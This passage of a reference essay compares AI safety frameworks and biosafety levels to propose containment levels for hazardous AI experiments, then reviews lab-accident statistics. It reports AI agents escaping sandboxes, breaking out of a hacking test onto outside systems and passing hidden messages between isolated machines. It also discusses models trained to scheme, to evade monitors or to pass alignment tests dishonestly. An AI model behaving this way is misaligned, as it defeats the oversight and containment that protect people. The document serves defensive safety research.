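Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as a model that helps to train its own successor. A model trained to scheme but kept in a locked-down experiment meets neither condition, so it could stay below the threshold however hostile it is. This is sensible in that containment does reduce the danger. But because the grade already depends on the containment, a researcher can't use it to decide how much containment the model needs.

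The recommendations have a similar gap. At the research threshold, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, on purpose or by accident, or, failing that, that the models probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe on their own. Researchers who build a scheming model have given it dangerous goals on purpose, so they can only use the second argument. Their evidence has to come from the model's limited abilities and the barriers around it.

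Anthropic has since declared that it meets the research threshold, which is met if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company based this declaration on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold.

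Both statements can be true, because a doubled pace of progress describes a company's research rather than any one model. That makes the threshold an odd guide to containment. A researcher at Anthropic now knows that the company has crossed the threshold, but this doesn't help the researcher decide how to contain a particular experiment.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further on November 30 and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A pause on release doesn't stop experiments on unreleased models, and it may lead to more of them, since a company that holds a model back has more reason to study what is wrong with it.

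Risk Reports may come closer to covering experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and has a section on sandboxing in training and evaluations. But the policy only requires the reports to cover released models and the riskier models that staff use internally, so they might not have to cover a model organism that researchers train for one study and then delete.

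### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels are about theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker it should stop:

- SL1: an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000.
- SL2: a professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000, usually looking for easy targets.
- SL3: a criminal group or an insider, with a team of about ten experts, several months and up to $1 million.
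- SL4: a standard operation by one of the world's leading state hacking agencies, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- SL5: a top-priority operation by the most capable of those agencies, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

One advantage of defining levels by attacker rather than by a list of controls is that a laboratory must improve its controls as attackers get better to stay at the same level. Defining levels this way also makes other schemes easier to compare. For example, ASL-3 security is roughly SL3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders, and Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4.

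Nobody seems to have reached SL5. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, considers it currently impossible. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched what it calls moonshot research projects, aimed at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

To choose a level on RAND's scale for a model, a developer needs to judge separately how much harm a thief could do with it. Anthropic thinks developers at the research threshold would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. It has now declared that threshold met, but it has not committed to SL4 unilaterally. So if Anthropic built the large scheming model today, it would be committed to weaker security than it recommends for the industry.

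The scale also has little to do with the other two hazards. A laboratory could reach SL5 and still let a hacking model loose on the internet through a badly configured test, or publish a paper explaining how to make one.

### The UK institute's three axes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, starts with the planned test when choosing how strongly to isolate a model. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes AISI's protocol for making that choice, which treats isolation as three separate questions.

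Tooling isolation limits which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps whatever the model runs from escaping the sandbox into the host computer. Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

Separating these is useful because experiments often need loose limits on one axis and strict limits on another. In the cyber test, the model needs plenty of tools, or it would look less capable than it is, but it should have no route to real networks. In the biology part of the gpt-oss study, the model needed to browse the web but had less need to run arbitrary code. A single scale would tighten all the limits together, which could ruin either experiment. The early recombinant DNA rules also had separate grades for the building and the weakened host.

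At AISI, the senior person responsible for an evaluation and the technical leads choose measures case by case, according to its risks, rather than applying a fixed set to each type of test. The toolkit offers sandboxes of different strengths, from simple containers (isolated processes that share the host's operating system) to full virtual machines for high-risk work. This approach fits the experiment better than an ASL does. But two laboratories could isolate the same test quite differently, so an outsider can't learn much from hearing that a laboratory "followed the protocol".

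The protocol also covers only part of the problem, because the model itself runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, AISI's testing software, Inspect, runs it inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore limits what the model can do with its tools but does not protect the model's weights.

When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It also tests whether models can escape sandboxes, and at the time it was still researching defences against misaligned models that might attack them. It mentions a future risk that a model might attack Inspect through the text passing out of the sandbox.

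### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. The framework calls for safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability, so the Critical threshold matters more for experiments.

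The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. For many of them, the company recommends a security level based on RAND's scale.

Both companies have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic never had one. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed further assessment, and Williams and Freund note that version 3 removed the references to them without giving a reason.

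Google DeepMind's framework also deals with deception more directly than the others. One of its levels concerns whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. But this is still a test of ability, so a model that could undermine its developers but has no inclination to do so would get the same grade as one that researchers had trained to try.

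### Running the four cases through the schemes

| Test case | Anthropic's thresholds | RAND's levels | AISI's axes | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small misaligned model | Far below all of them | No reason to guard weights that are already public | Little isolation needed if it only answers questions | Far below all of them |
| Worst-case fine-tune | Helps to grade the original model; no separate rule for the fine-tuned copy | Measures against each kind of thief, but no rule for choosing the level | Controls on browsing and running code | Helps to grade the original model; no separate rule for the copy |
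| Cyber test with safeguards off | No threshold for hacking | Protects the weights, not the systems the model might attack | Many tools, with strict host and network isolation | Hacking thresholds apply to the model, not to the test's design |
| Large scheming model | Same capability grade as before the scheming training; misalignment threshold depends on its role and access | High level if the weights are valuable; no rule for what the model itself might do | Strict isolation, with defences against hostile models unfinished | Same capability grade as before the scheming training |

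AISI's axes work best for the cyber test, because the main hazard there is a model reaching something outside its environment. The capability thresholds are most useful for the worst-case fine-tune, but indirectly. OpenAI used its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss to grade the model it would release to the public, and had to decide separately how to handle the fine-tuned version, which was more dangerous.

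If that copy had reached High, a developer following the framework would have had good reason to hold back the release. But the developer would still have had a proven biological hazard in storage, which a rule about release doesn't address.

A weak model trained to deceive ranks as harmless on every capability scale, and this is mostly correct. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to seek world takeover would not succeed, and it does not need the equivalent of a BSL-4 laboratory. But the low grade does not account for the training method, which might also work on a large model.

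The more serious gap appears with a strong model. Suppose a laboratory makes two copies of its best model and trains one of them to scheme. If the training leaves its abilities unchanged, the two copies have the same capability grade, and a thief would find them about equally useful, but the copy trained to scheme might be looking for a way to escape. The tier systems were built mainly for models whose developers are trying to make them safe, so they have no step for raising a model's grade when its developer has deliberately made it less safe.

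### What it would take to grade the experiment

Someone grading an experiment could reasonably start with the model's capability, since this limits how much harm is possible. The existing thresholds are useful for this step and should be kept. The grader would then consider whether the researchers plan to remove safeguards, add a dangerous skill or train in a hostile disposition, and which tools and networks the model will have during the work. Biosafety reviewers similarly ask whether a technician is testing a blood sample or growing the bacterium.

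The grade should also reflect what the model could become by the end of the experiment. Anthropic's original 1% rule did something like this for ordinary models by counting abilities that cheap further training could add. For the worst-case fine-tune, this approach would mean guarding the model from the start as if the training will succeed, because researchers can't recall a copy stolen halfway through.

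A single number probably can't specify the protection an experiment needs, because the four test cases need different kinds. One option is to grade the hazards of theft, outside action and recipes separately, as AISI does with its three kinds of isolation, and set minimum measures for each grade, as the biosafety manual does. Separate grades would be less simple than a single label like "BSL-3", but a laboratory would be less likely to buy expensive security against the wrong hazard.

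## The barriers a containment level for AI experiments would need

No single barrier stops all three hazards, so a containment level has to combine several, as a biosafety level does.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed an early version of graded containment in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Planning for an AI at least as capable as a person, they sorted measures into light, medium and heavy containment, mostly by how much each would inconvenience researchers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes. Medium containment adds measures that are modestly inconvenient, such as constant outside supervision. Heavy containment has to hold against an AI much smarter than the people containing it, so it uses drastic measures, such as allowing the AI to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, with the answers shuffled.

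Grading containment measures by how inconvenient they are makes some sense. Babcock and colleagues feared that researchers would break something important to get around an annoying measure, and that a developer using heavy containment would fall behind its competitors. But a researcher can't use this grading to determine how much containment an experiment needs, a question Babcock and colleagues left to later work. They meant containment to let researchers study an unsafe AI while learning to build a safe one, and didn't expect it to keep an AI safe forever.

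### Network isolation and air gaps

Network isolation keeps a model from acting on outside systems. The model's commands run in a sandbox that can connect only to systems the testers have approved. An air gap removes the physical connection to every outside network, which leaves much less to misconfigure.

Most sandboxes need some outside help, for example to install software, and every service that provides it is a possible way out. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its new controls so that breaking into one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

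Several layers of containment help because each one probably has flaws. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product of their day had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They recommended stacking different kinds of sandbox, so that a model that breaks out of one is still inside another that works differently, and the attempt may set off an alarm.

An air gap also doesn't stop a model from tampering with its own tests, the systems that monitor it or the hardware it runs on, as Babcock and colleagues point out. A large model runs on many connected machines, so the air gap has to surround the whole cluster, and the model may be able to move between machines inside it. This is a good reason to treat host isolation and network isolation separately, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

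The nearest biological counterparts to isolation are the safety cabinet and the inward airflow of a BSL-3 building. Isolation, however good, does not prevent theft by staff or the publication of recipes.

### Weights that nobody can copy out

Guarding the weights prevents theft and stops the model from copying itself elsewhere. Researchers rarely need the weights file itself. They can send prompts and training data through a controlled service, while the weights stay encrypted in storage and only the machines running the model can decrypt them.

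A laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves its network. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes, which would take about 230 days to copy out at 100 kilobytes per second. The same limit protects a small model much less. The weights of a model with 3 billion parameters fill 6 gigabytes, which would take about 17 hours.

If a worst-case fine-tune starts from a public model, a thief needs to steal only what the fine-tuning changed, which can be a much smaller file than the full model. A cap on outgoing data therefore can't replace strict control over who gets access.

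OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls and egress controls (limits on what leaves a network) among the company's defences. After the July break-out, the company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and began tightening access to weights, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). RAND's security levels already provide a scale for how strong such measures should be.

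These measures do little about a model that has tools and an internet connection, since it can do harm without moving its weights. They also don't protect the method used to make the model. Microbiologists use locked freezers and inventories for the same purpose, but they can detect theft more easily because a stolen vial is missing from the freezer, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

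### A cap on computing power

Computing power determines how many copies of a model can run at once, how long each can work and how far a fine-tuning run can go. To cap it, a laboratory gives the experiment a fixed amount of chip time, and a system outside the researchers' control stops the experiment when that time runs out.

The main benefit of a cap on scale is that accidents stay smaller. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI controls research more tightly than public use partly because research set-ups can be larger. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents (copies of a model working with tools) on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A break-out by 10,000 agents would be much harder to handle than a break-out by one, especially if they shared what they learned. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning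 were the main cause of the July break-out, so a cap on reasoning might have helped.

A cap also stops researchers from accidentally training a model much further than they planned. But one agent on a small budget can still do harm, a thief can run stolen weights on other computers, and a cap doesn't make a recipe harder to copy. A cap that is too tight makes a model look weaker than it is, which defeats the purpose of some experiments.

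The biological counterpart is a limit on volume. The *NIH Guidelines* have separate rules for cultures of more than 10 litres.

### Vetted staff who can't act alone

Someone has to have access to the model, and that person could steal it, misuse it or let it out. Babcock and colleagues were fairly optimistic about this problem because only a handful of people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Ordinary computer security has to cope with careless people all over a company. But the AI might try to manipulate those few people in extremely clever ways. Babcock and colleagues also considered the possibility of an employee deliberately releasing the AI for ideological reasons.

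Joint authorisation requires two people to approve any dangerous step, such as copying the weights, opening a network connection or restarting a halted run. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a manipulative model has to persuade two people. This only works if the second person checks the request, and people who approve dozens of routine requests a day probably won't.

Reducing standing privileges, the permissions that people and programs hold even when they don't need them, would also help. OpenAI did this after the July break-out. Babcock and colleagues also suggested keeping an AI from building up information about its researchers between runs, so that it has less to use in persuading them.

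Laboratories restrict access from BSL-2 upwards, and for the most dangerous agents US rules require a government background check on everyone with access. Vetted staff can still make honest mistakes, such as a wrong network setting, though a second person may catch some of these. Staff who change jobs will also still remember any recipe they learned.

### Live monitoring and a halt order

Monitoring makes up for failures in the other barriers. If a model finds a hole in its sandbox, someone watching it may still have time to stop it before it does much harm.

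Babcock and colleagues called such automatic alarms tripwires and distinguished two types. A technical tripwire reacts to how a program runs, such as code executing where it shouldn't. A semantic tripwire reacts to what the AI is thinking, such as a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew how the AIs in question would work.

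Semantic tripwires are now practical, at least in part, because many models write out their reasoning in words before they act. The system that OpenAI described in August starts with detectors that use little computing power to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. These pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI says the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

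The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the work if they don't. Requiring staff to prove the alarm false is sensible because those under pressure to finish an experiment would otherwise have a reason to wait for more evidence before pausing.

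There is some evidence that this works. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved inside the company, new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, had they been running on the July test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-out reached another company's systems. But known misbehaviour is easier to catch, and OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the July case.

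A monitor can also catch only what it can observe. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, and OpenAI tests its models for this, 日本時事新聞 reports. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that raises too many false alarms. Monitoring can't detect a stolen copy running on someone else's computers, or stop a reader from using a published recipe.

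High-containment biology laboratories similarly monitor their airflow, but they have no real counterpart to the halt order, because nobody can pause a bacterium. Being able to halt an AI model is one of the few things that make it easier to contain than a microbe, if every copy is still on machines the laboratory controls.

### Checking findings before release

The barriers described so far do little to stop recipes from spreading, so someone needs to review what the researchers plan to publish. The reviewer can consider the result, the method, the dataset and the weights separately. OpenAI did roughly this with its worst-case fine-tune of gpt-oss.

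Deciding what to publish is hard when defenders need the same information as attackers, as with emergent misalignment. One compromise is to publish the result and share the full method only with researchers who have a reason to use it. The protection weakens as more people receive the method, and others can learn from the result alone that the ability is possible.

Reviewers should look at the plan before the experiment starts. Virologists learned this in 2011, when a US advisory board asked two teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets to leave out the details of their methods. By then the teams had finished the work and sent their papers to journals. The board later approved revised versions, and both papers came out in full in 2012.

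Reviewing findings does not protect against a break-out or a theft, because it happens at the end of an experiment and much of the danger comes earlier.

### Destroying the model afterwards

Deleting the weights prevents anyone from stealing or misusing them later, but it's easy to miss a copy. Training runs save intermediate versions, and backup systems copy files automatically, so the laboratory has to keep a record of every copy from the start. If it kept the weights encrypted, it can make all the encrypted copies useless at once by destroying the key.

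Deleting a model doesn't undo anything it did while it was running. If the training recipe survives, someone can also rebuild the model for the cost of training it. Deletion therefore achieves little for the small misaligned model, which is trivially cheap to retrain, but a lot for a worst-case fine-tune that would cost an attacker millions of dollars to reproduce.

A dangerous model can be worth keeping because other researchers may want to check the findings, or investigators may need to examine it after an accident. Quarantining the weights, as OpenAI did after July, makes this possible, but the weights could still be stolen. Microbiologists routinely sterilise their waste, but they have faced the same dilemma over smallpox. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus decades after the disease was eradicated, because the World Health Organization's member states have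 repeatedly put off its destruction.

### Making the subject less dangerous

At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues trusted weakened bacteria more than buildings to contain experiments. AI researchers can similarly experiment on a model that would do little harm even if every barrier failed. Such a model is also not worth stealing, so this choice reduces the risks from both escape and theft. The experiment's method is still a hazard if it would also work on a stronger model.

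The simplest approach is to use the smallest model that shows the effect. Researchers can start with a tiny model and move up in size until the effect appears. Changing the training data often lets them use an even smaller model, since training on bad advice has produced emergent misalignment in far smaller models than training on insecure code reliably does. Someone who needs a misaligned model to test a repair method can therefore probably use a small one, though some findings won't carry over to larger models.

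Researchers could also use a model that lacks dangerous abilities. A study of deception, for example, doesn't need a model that understands virology, so it could use one trained without virology data. This protection is harder to remove than trained refusals, which cheap fine-tuning can undo. But training a new model is expensive if no suitable one exists, and web access or further training might supply the missing knowledge. Leaving out hacking knowledge is harder, because most useful models need to write code.

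Researchers can also give the model a bad disposition that shows up only in a harmless task. In the experiment from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the model secretly aims to tell users that it hates them. If this model got out, some users would receive a rude message. The researchers still learn whether the model can hide an aim during training, which is what they wanted to know.

The disposition might affect the model's behavior outside its intended task. Emergent misalignment spread well beyond the coding task that caused it, and standard tests can miss it when it appears only in response to a particular cue. So researchers would need to test a model well outside its intended task before treating the disposition as harmless.

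No test of an AI model's disposition could support anything like the one-in-100-million limit on escape in the *NIH Guidelines*. Size and missing abilities seem safer to rely on, because researchers control them directly and don't have to infer them from the model's behavior. A large model with a supposedly confined disposition should keep the containment it would need without that disposition.

### OpenAI's offline training

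The strictest arrangement that any developer has described publicly is OpenAI's, from October and November 2026. It combines many of the barriers that a containment level would need, and it shows what a well-funded laboratory can do. But OpenAI built it for training and testing its most advanced models in general, not as a containment level for hazardous experiments.

OpenAI no longer lets its advanced AI models use the live internet during training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models use a stored copy of the web instead, so they can still practise searching and reading pages but cannot contact anyone. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has stronger security.

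日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies on isolation at this stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

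OpenAI then had its strongest models try to break the barriers. According to Kitson, the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and found weaknesses. Some got out of their sandboxes, and others passed messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI contributed fixes to several widely used open-source projects and built new ways to detect hidden communication. 日本時事新聞 reports that this testing is continuing.

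These tests are better evidence than a list of controls because they could have shown that the barriers failed, and some of them did. One limit, which matters for the large scheming model, is that a testing model with hidden aims could find a hole and not report it. A laboratory that builds schemers would therefore also want human testers and, preferably, testing models from a different developer.

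OpenAI stops models through a central system that connects all the research work in which models produce output. Its *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt works on the machines that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The delay occurs because the machines briefly store an earlier permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the most advanced models also stop.

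The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In a September incident, the monitoring system detected a problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. A faster switch wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI now stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which may be the more important change.

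The isolation also isn't complete. Kitson reports that some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, so OpenAI doesn't consider full isolation feasible for now. The company also told reporters that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past the barriers, but that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

OpenAI's rules already include some grading. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work with its specialist hacking models and with Astra, a then-unreleased model that the company thought might have reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It required the same security for all other hacking-related work. A weaker model therefore also gets the strictest security when it is used for hacking, which comes closer to grading the experiment than any of the capability thresholds does.

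In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

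OpenAI loosens the restrictions when a model leaves research, but the model has to pass alignment tests first. 日本時事新聞 explains that employees then use it with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on filters. A deliberately misaligned model should never reach this stage, because its makers have trained it to fail those tests or to pass them dishonestly.

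### An illustrative ladder

The table below is original to this reference and shows how the barriers could fit together in a fixed bundle. No laboratory or government uses it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | Small open model without tools | Moderately capable model with tools, or a stronger one with a harmless fault | Strong model with safeguards removed or a dangerous skill trained in | Strong model trained to deceive or resist its developers |
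| Network | Ordinary research network | Sandbox with a short list of approved connections | Offline cluster with several different layers of isolation and stored web pages | Separate offline site |
| Weights | May be public | On a controlled server, with a record of every copy | Stay inside the cluster, with a cap on outgoing data | Never leave the site |
| Computing power | No special cap | Budget agreed in advance | Cap that the researchers can't raise | Same cap, with a pause for review at each planned stage |
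| Staff | Ordinary research staff | Named staff with specific training | Small vetted team, with two people needed for any dangerous step | Same, plus an independent officer with power to stop the work |
| Monitoring | Ordinary records | Regular checks of the model's activity | Live monitoring of all output, with automatic halts | Same, with people watching whenever the model runs |
| Findings | Open publication | Check by someone outside the project | Results public, methods withheld unless reviewers agree | Nothing leaves the site without review |
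| Afterwards | Researchers may keep or publish the weights | Deletion by an agreed date | Deletion, or quarantine for a stated reason | Destruction of the weights and every copy |

Each level is at least as strict as the one below it in every row, much as biosafety levels build on each other. An experiment would start at the level its worst hazard requires. Whoever assesses the risk could then relax a requirement that guards against a hazard the experiment doesn't have, as long as they write down the reason. For example, a model that only answers written questions may not need an offline cluster.

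The small misaligned model belongs at level 1, because it has little power to act and both the models and the recipe are already public. Containing a new copy would cost money without protecting anyone. But an experiment that applies the same recipe to a leading model and gives it tools belongs at level 3 at least.

The worst-case fine-tune belongs at level 3 from the start of its training, mainly because of the risk of theft. Stored web pages could replace some, but probably not all, of the live browsing in the biology part of the gpt-oss study. If the finished model turns out to be no more dangerous than models anyone can download, as roughly happened with gpt-oss, the laboratory could move later work on it down to level 2. Asilomar similarly allowed lower containment for DNA that proved harmless.

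The level needed for the cyber test depends most on how strong the model is. A model as weak at hacking as gpt-oss can take the test at level 2. A model that might succeed needs level 3, with the network and monitoring rows applied in full. A new leading model should start at level 3 even if its developer expects it to fail, because the test is meant to check that expectation.

Testers who remove a model's refusals can still keep its other safeguards. In the July tests, OpenAI left out the monitors, the automatic review of risky actions, and the instructions that its public products give to models. In later experiments, the public ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. Some of these safeguards might change the result of a hacking test, but a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm shouldn't change it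 much.

OpenAI's current arrangement roughly matches level 3 in the network and monitoring rows. If its testing agents still kept escaping, a hacking test on an equally capable model would have to move to level 4 or be postponed.

The large scheming model belongs at level 4 because it combines all three hazards and might work against the barriers. The site is separate so that a mistake inside has no network to spread to. People have to watch whenever the model runs because a model that recognises automated monitoring may behave well until it finds a gap. An independent officer is needed because the researchers have spent months on the experiment and want to finish it, and because the model may have been talking to them the whole time. The weights must be deleted at the end, since a stored copy would still be valuable and hostile.

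Even so, this research shouldn't begin at level 4. A laboratory can first use small models with harmless secrets, at level 1 or 2, to investigate most of its questions about detecting deception. It should build the large schemer only for a question it has failed to answer with the small models.

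## How often containment fails

Microbiologists have used graded containment for decades, so their accident records are the obvious place to check how often it fails. The AI record is much shorter, and most of it dates from 2026.

### Infections and escapes in biology

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) collects published reports of two kinds of accident. In a laboratory-acquired infection, someone who works or studies in a laboratory catches a disease there. In an escape, a pathogen gets past its containment, whether or not anyone falls ill. The reports covered 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes.

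Nearly half of the infections came from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and one US outbreak among students and laboratory staff accounted for 109 of these. Only three infections involved Risk Group 4 agents. Far fewer people work in BSL-4 laboratories, so the low count doesn't show that these laboratories are safer per hour of work.

Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections and ten of the 16 escapes. An engineering failure caused one escape, and the other five had no stated cause.

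Pathogens can escape because of procedural errors or faulty infrastructure. In April 2004, the SARS virus escaped from the Chinese National Institute of Virology in Beijing after a procedural error, and the outbreak exposed 747 people and infected 11. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked through old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England and contaminated nearby farms, which careful work at the bench would not have prevented.

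The third began in mid-2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, which had been using expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. That is about 34 times the number of laboratory-acquired infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted. An average failure rate can therefore be misleading, since one accident can do more harm than hundreds of others combined.

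The highest biosafety level has failed too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* traces a 2003 SARS infection in Taiwan to a BSL-4 laboratory.

The true totals are certainly higher. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out that few countries require anyone to report laboratory accidents. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice the earlier count. The three extra years probably don't explain the difference, so much of it likely comes from how the researchers searched.

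Counts like these also don't give a rate. The best US figures come from laboratories registered to hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as especially dangerous. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, these laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to a second person. So most lapses in a biology laboratory cause no harm, usually because another barrier holds or the exposure is too small to matter.

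### Two estimates of the same risk

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and roughly estimated how likely such research was to start a pandemic. They used influenza as their example because experiments had made bird flu spread between ferrets.

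Select-agent laboratories reported four infections at BSL-3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year).

They then needed the probability that an infected worker would set off a global outbreak. One simulation put this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by 5% gives 0.01%, and multiplying it by 60% gives 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%. Each laboratory would therefore have between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year.

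Based on past influenza pandemics, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because 1% of 24% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, is about 17 million. They combined the chance of a pandemic with its death toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. In nearly every laboratory-year there would be no deaths, and the average is high only because a pandemic could kill so many people.

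A second estimate used data from the BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. This gave a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year, which is higher than the first estimate.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, got a very different answer. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same select-agent reports but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore started from a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years, and then reduced it for each precaution in his own laboratory:

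- Tenfold for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, experienced staff and a rule that people handle animals in pairs.
- About threefold for vaccination, which he took to be 65% effective.
- Fivefold for antiviral drugs given straight after an exposure, which he took to be 80% effective.

With ten people working in the laboratory, this comes to less than one infection every million years. He then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine that worker, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not people. He concluded that an infection would spread to others far less than once every 33 billion years.

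| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | At least 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | About 2,000 times |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | About 20,000 times |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

Very little of this gap comes from the accident data. Fouchier's reading of the reports accounts for a factor of about 14, and his reductions for precautions and for the virus itself account for a further factor of about 3 million. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well individual safety measures work, and he assumed the tenfold reduction for his facility.

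In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every step of Fouchier's calculation. They called the factor of ten arbitrary and thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also said he had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the original data already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

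Their most important objection was that an accident can bypass the laboratory's precautions. In three incidents at the CDC that came to light in 2014, staff removed dangerous material from BSL-3 laboratories because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff in the original laboratory don't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

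In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), Lynn Klotz also challenged the estimate, contrasting Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million with the two in 1,000 calculated from CDC data. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier answered that Klotz hadn't explained how the numbers should change to reflect the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory.

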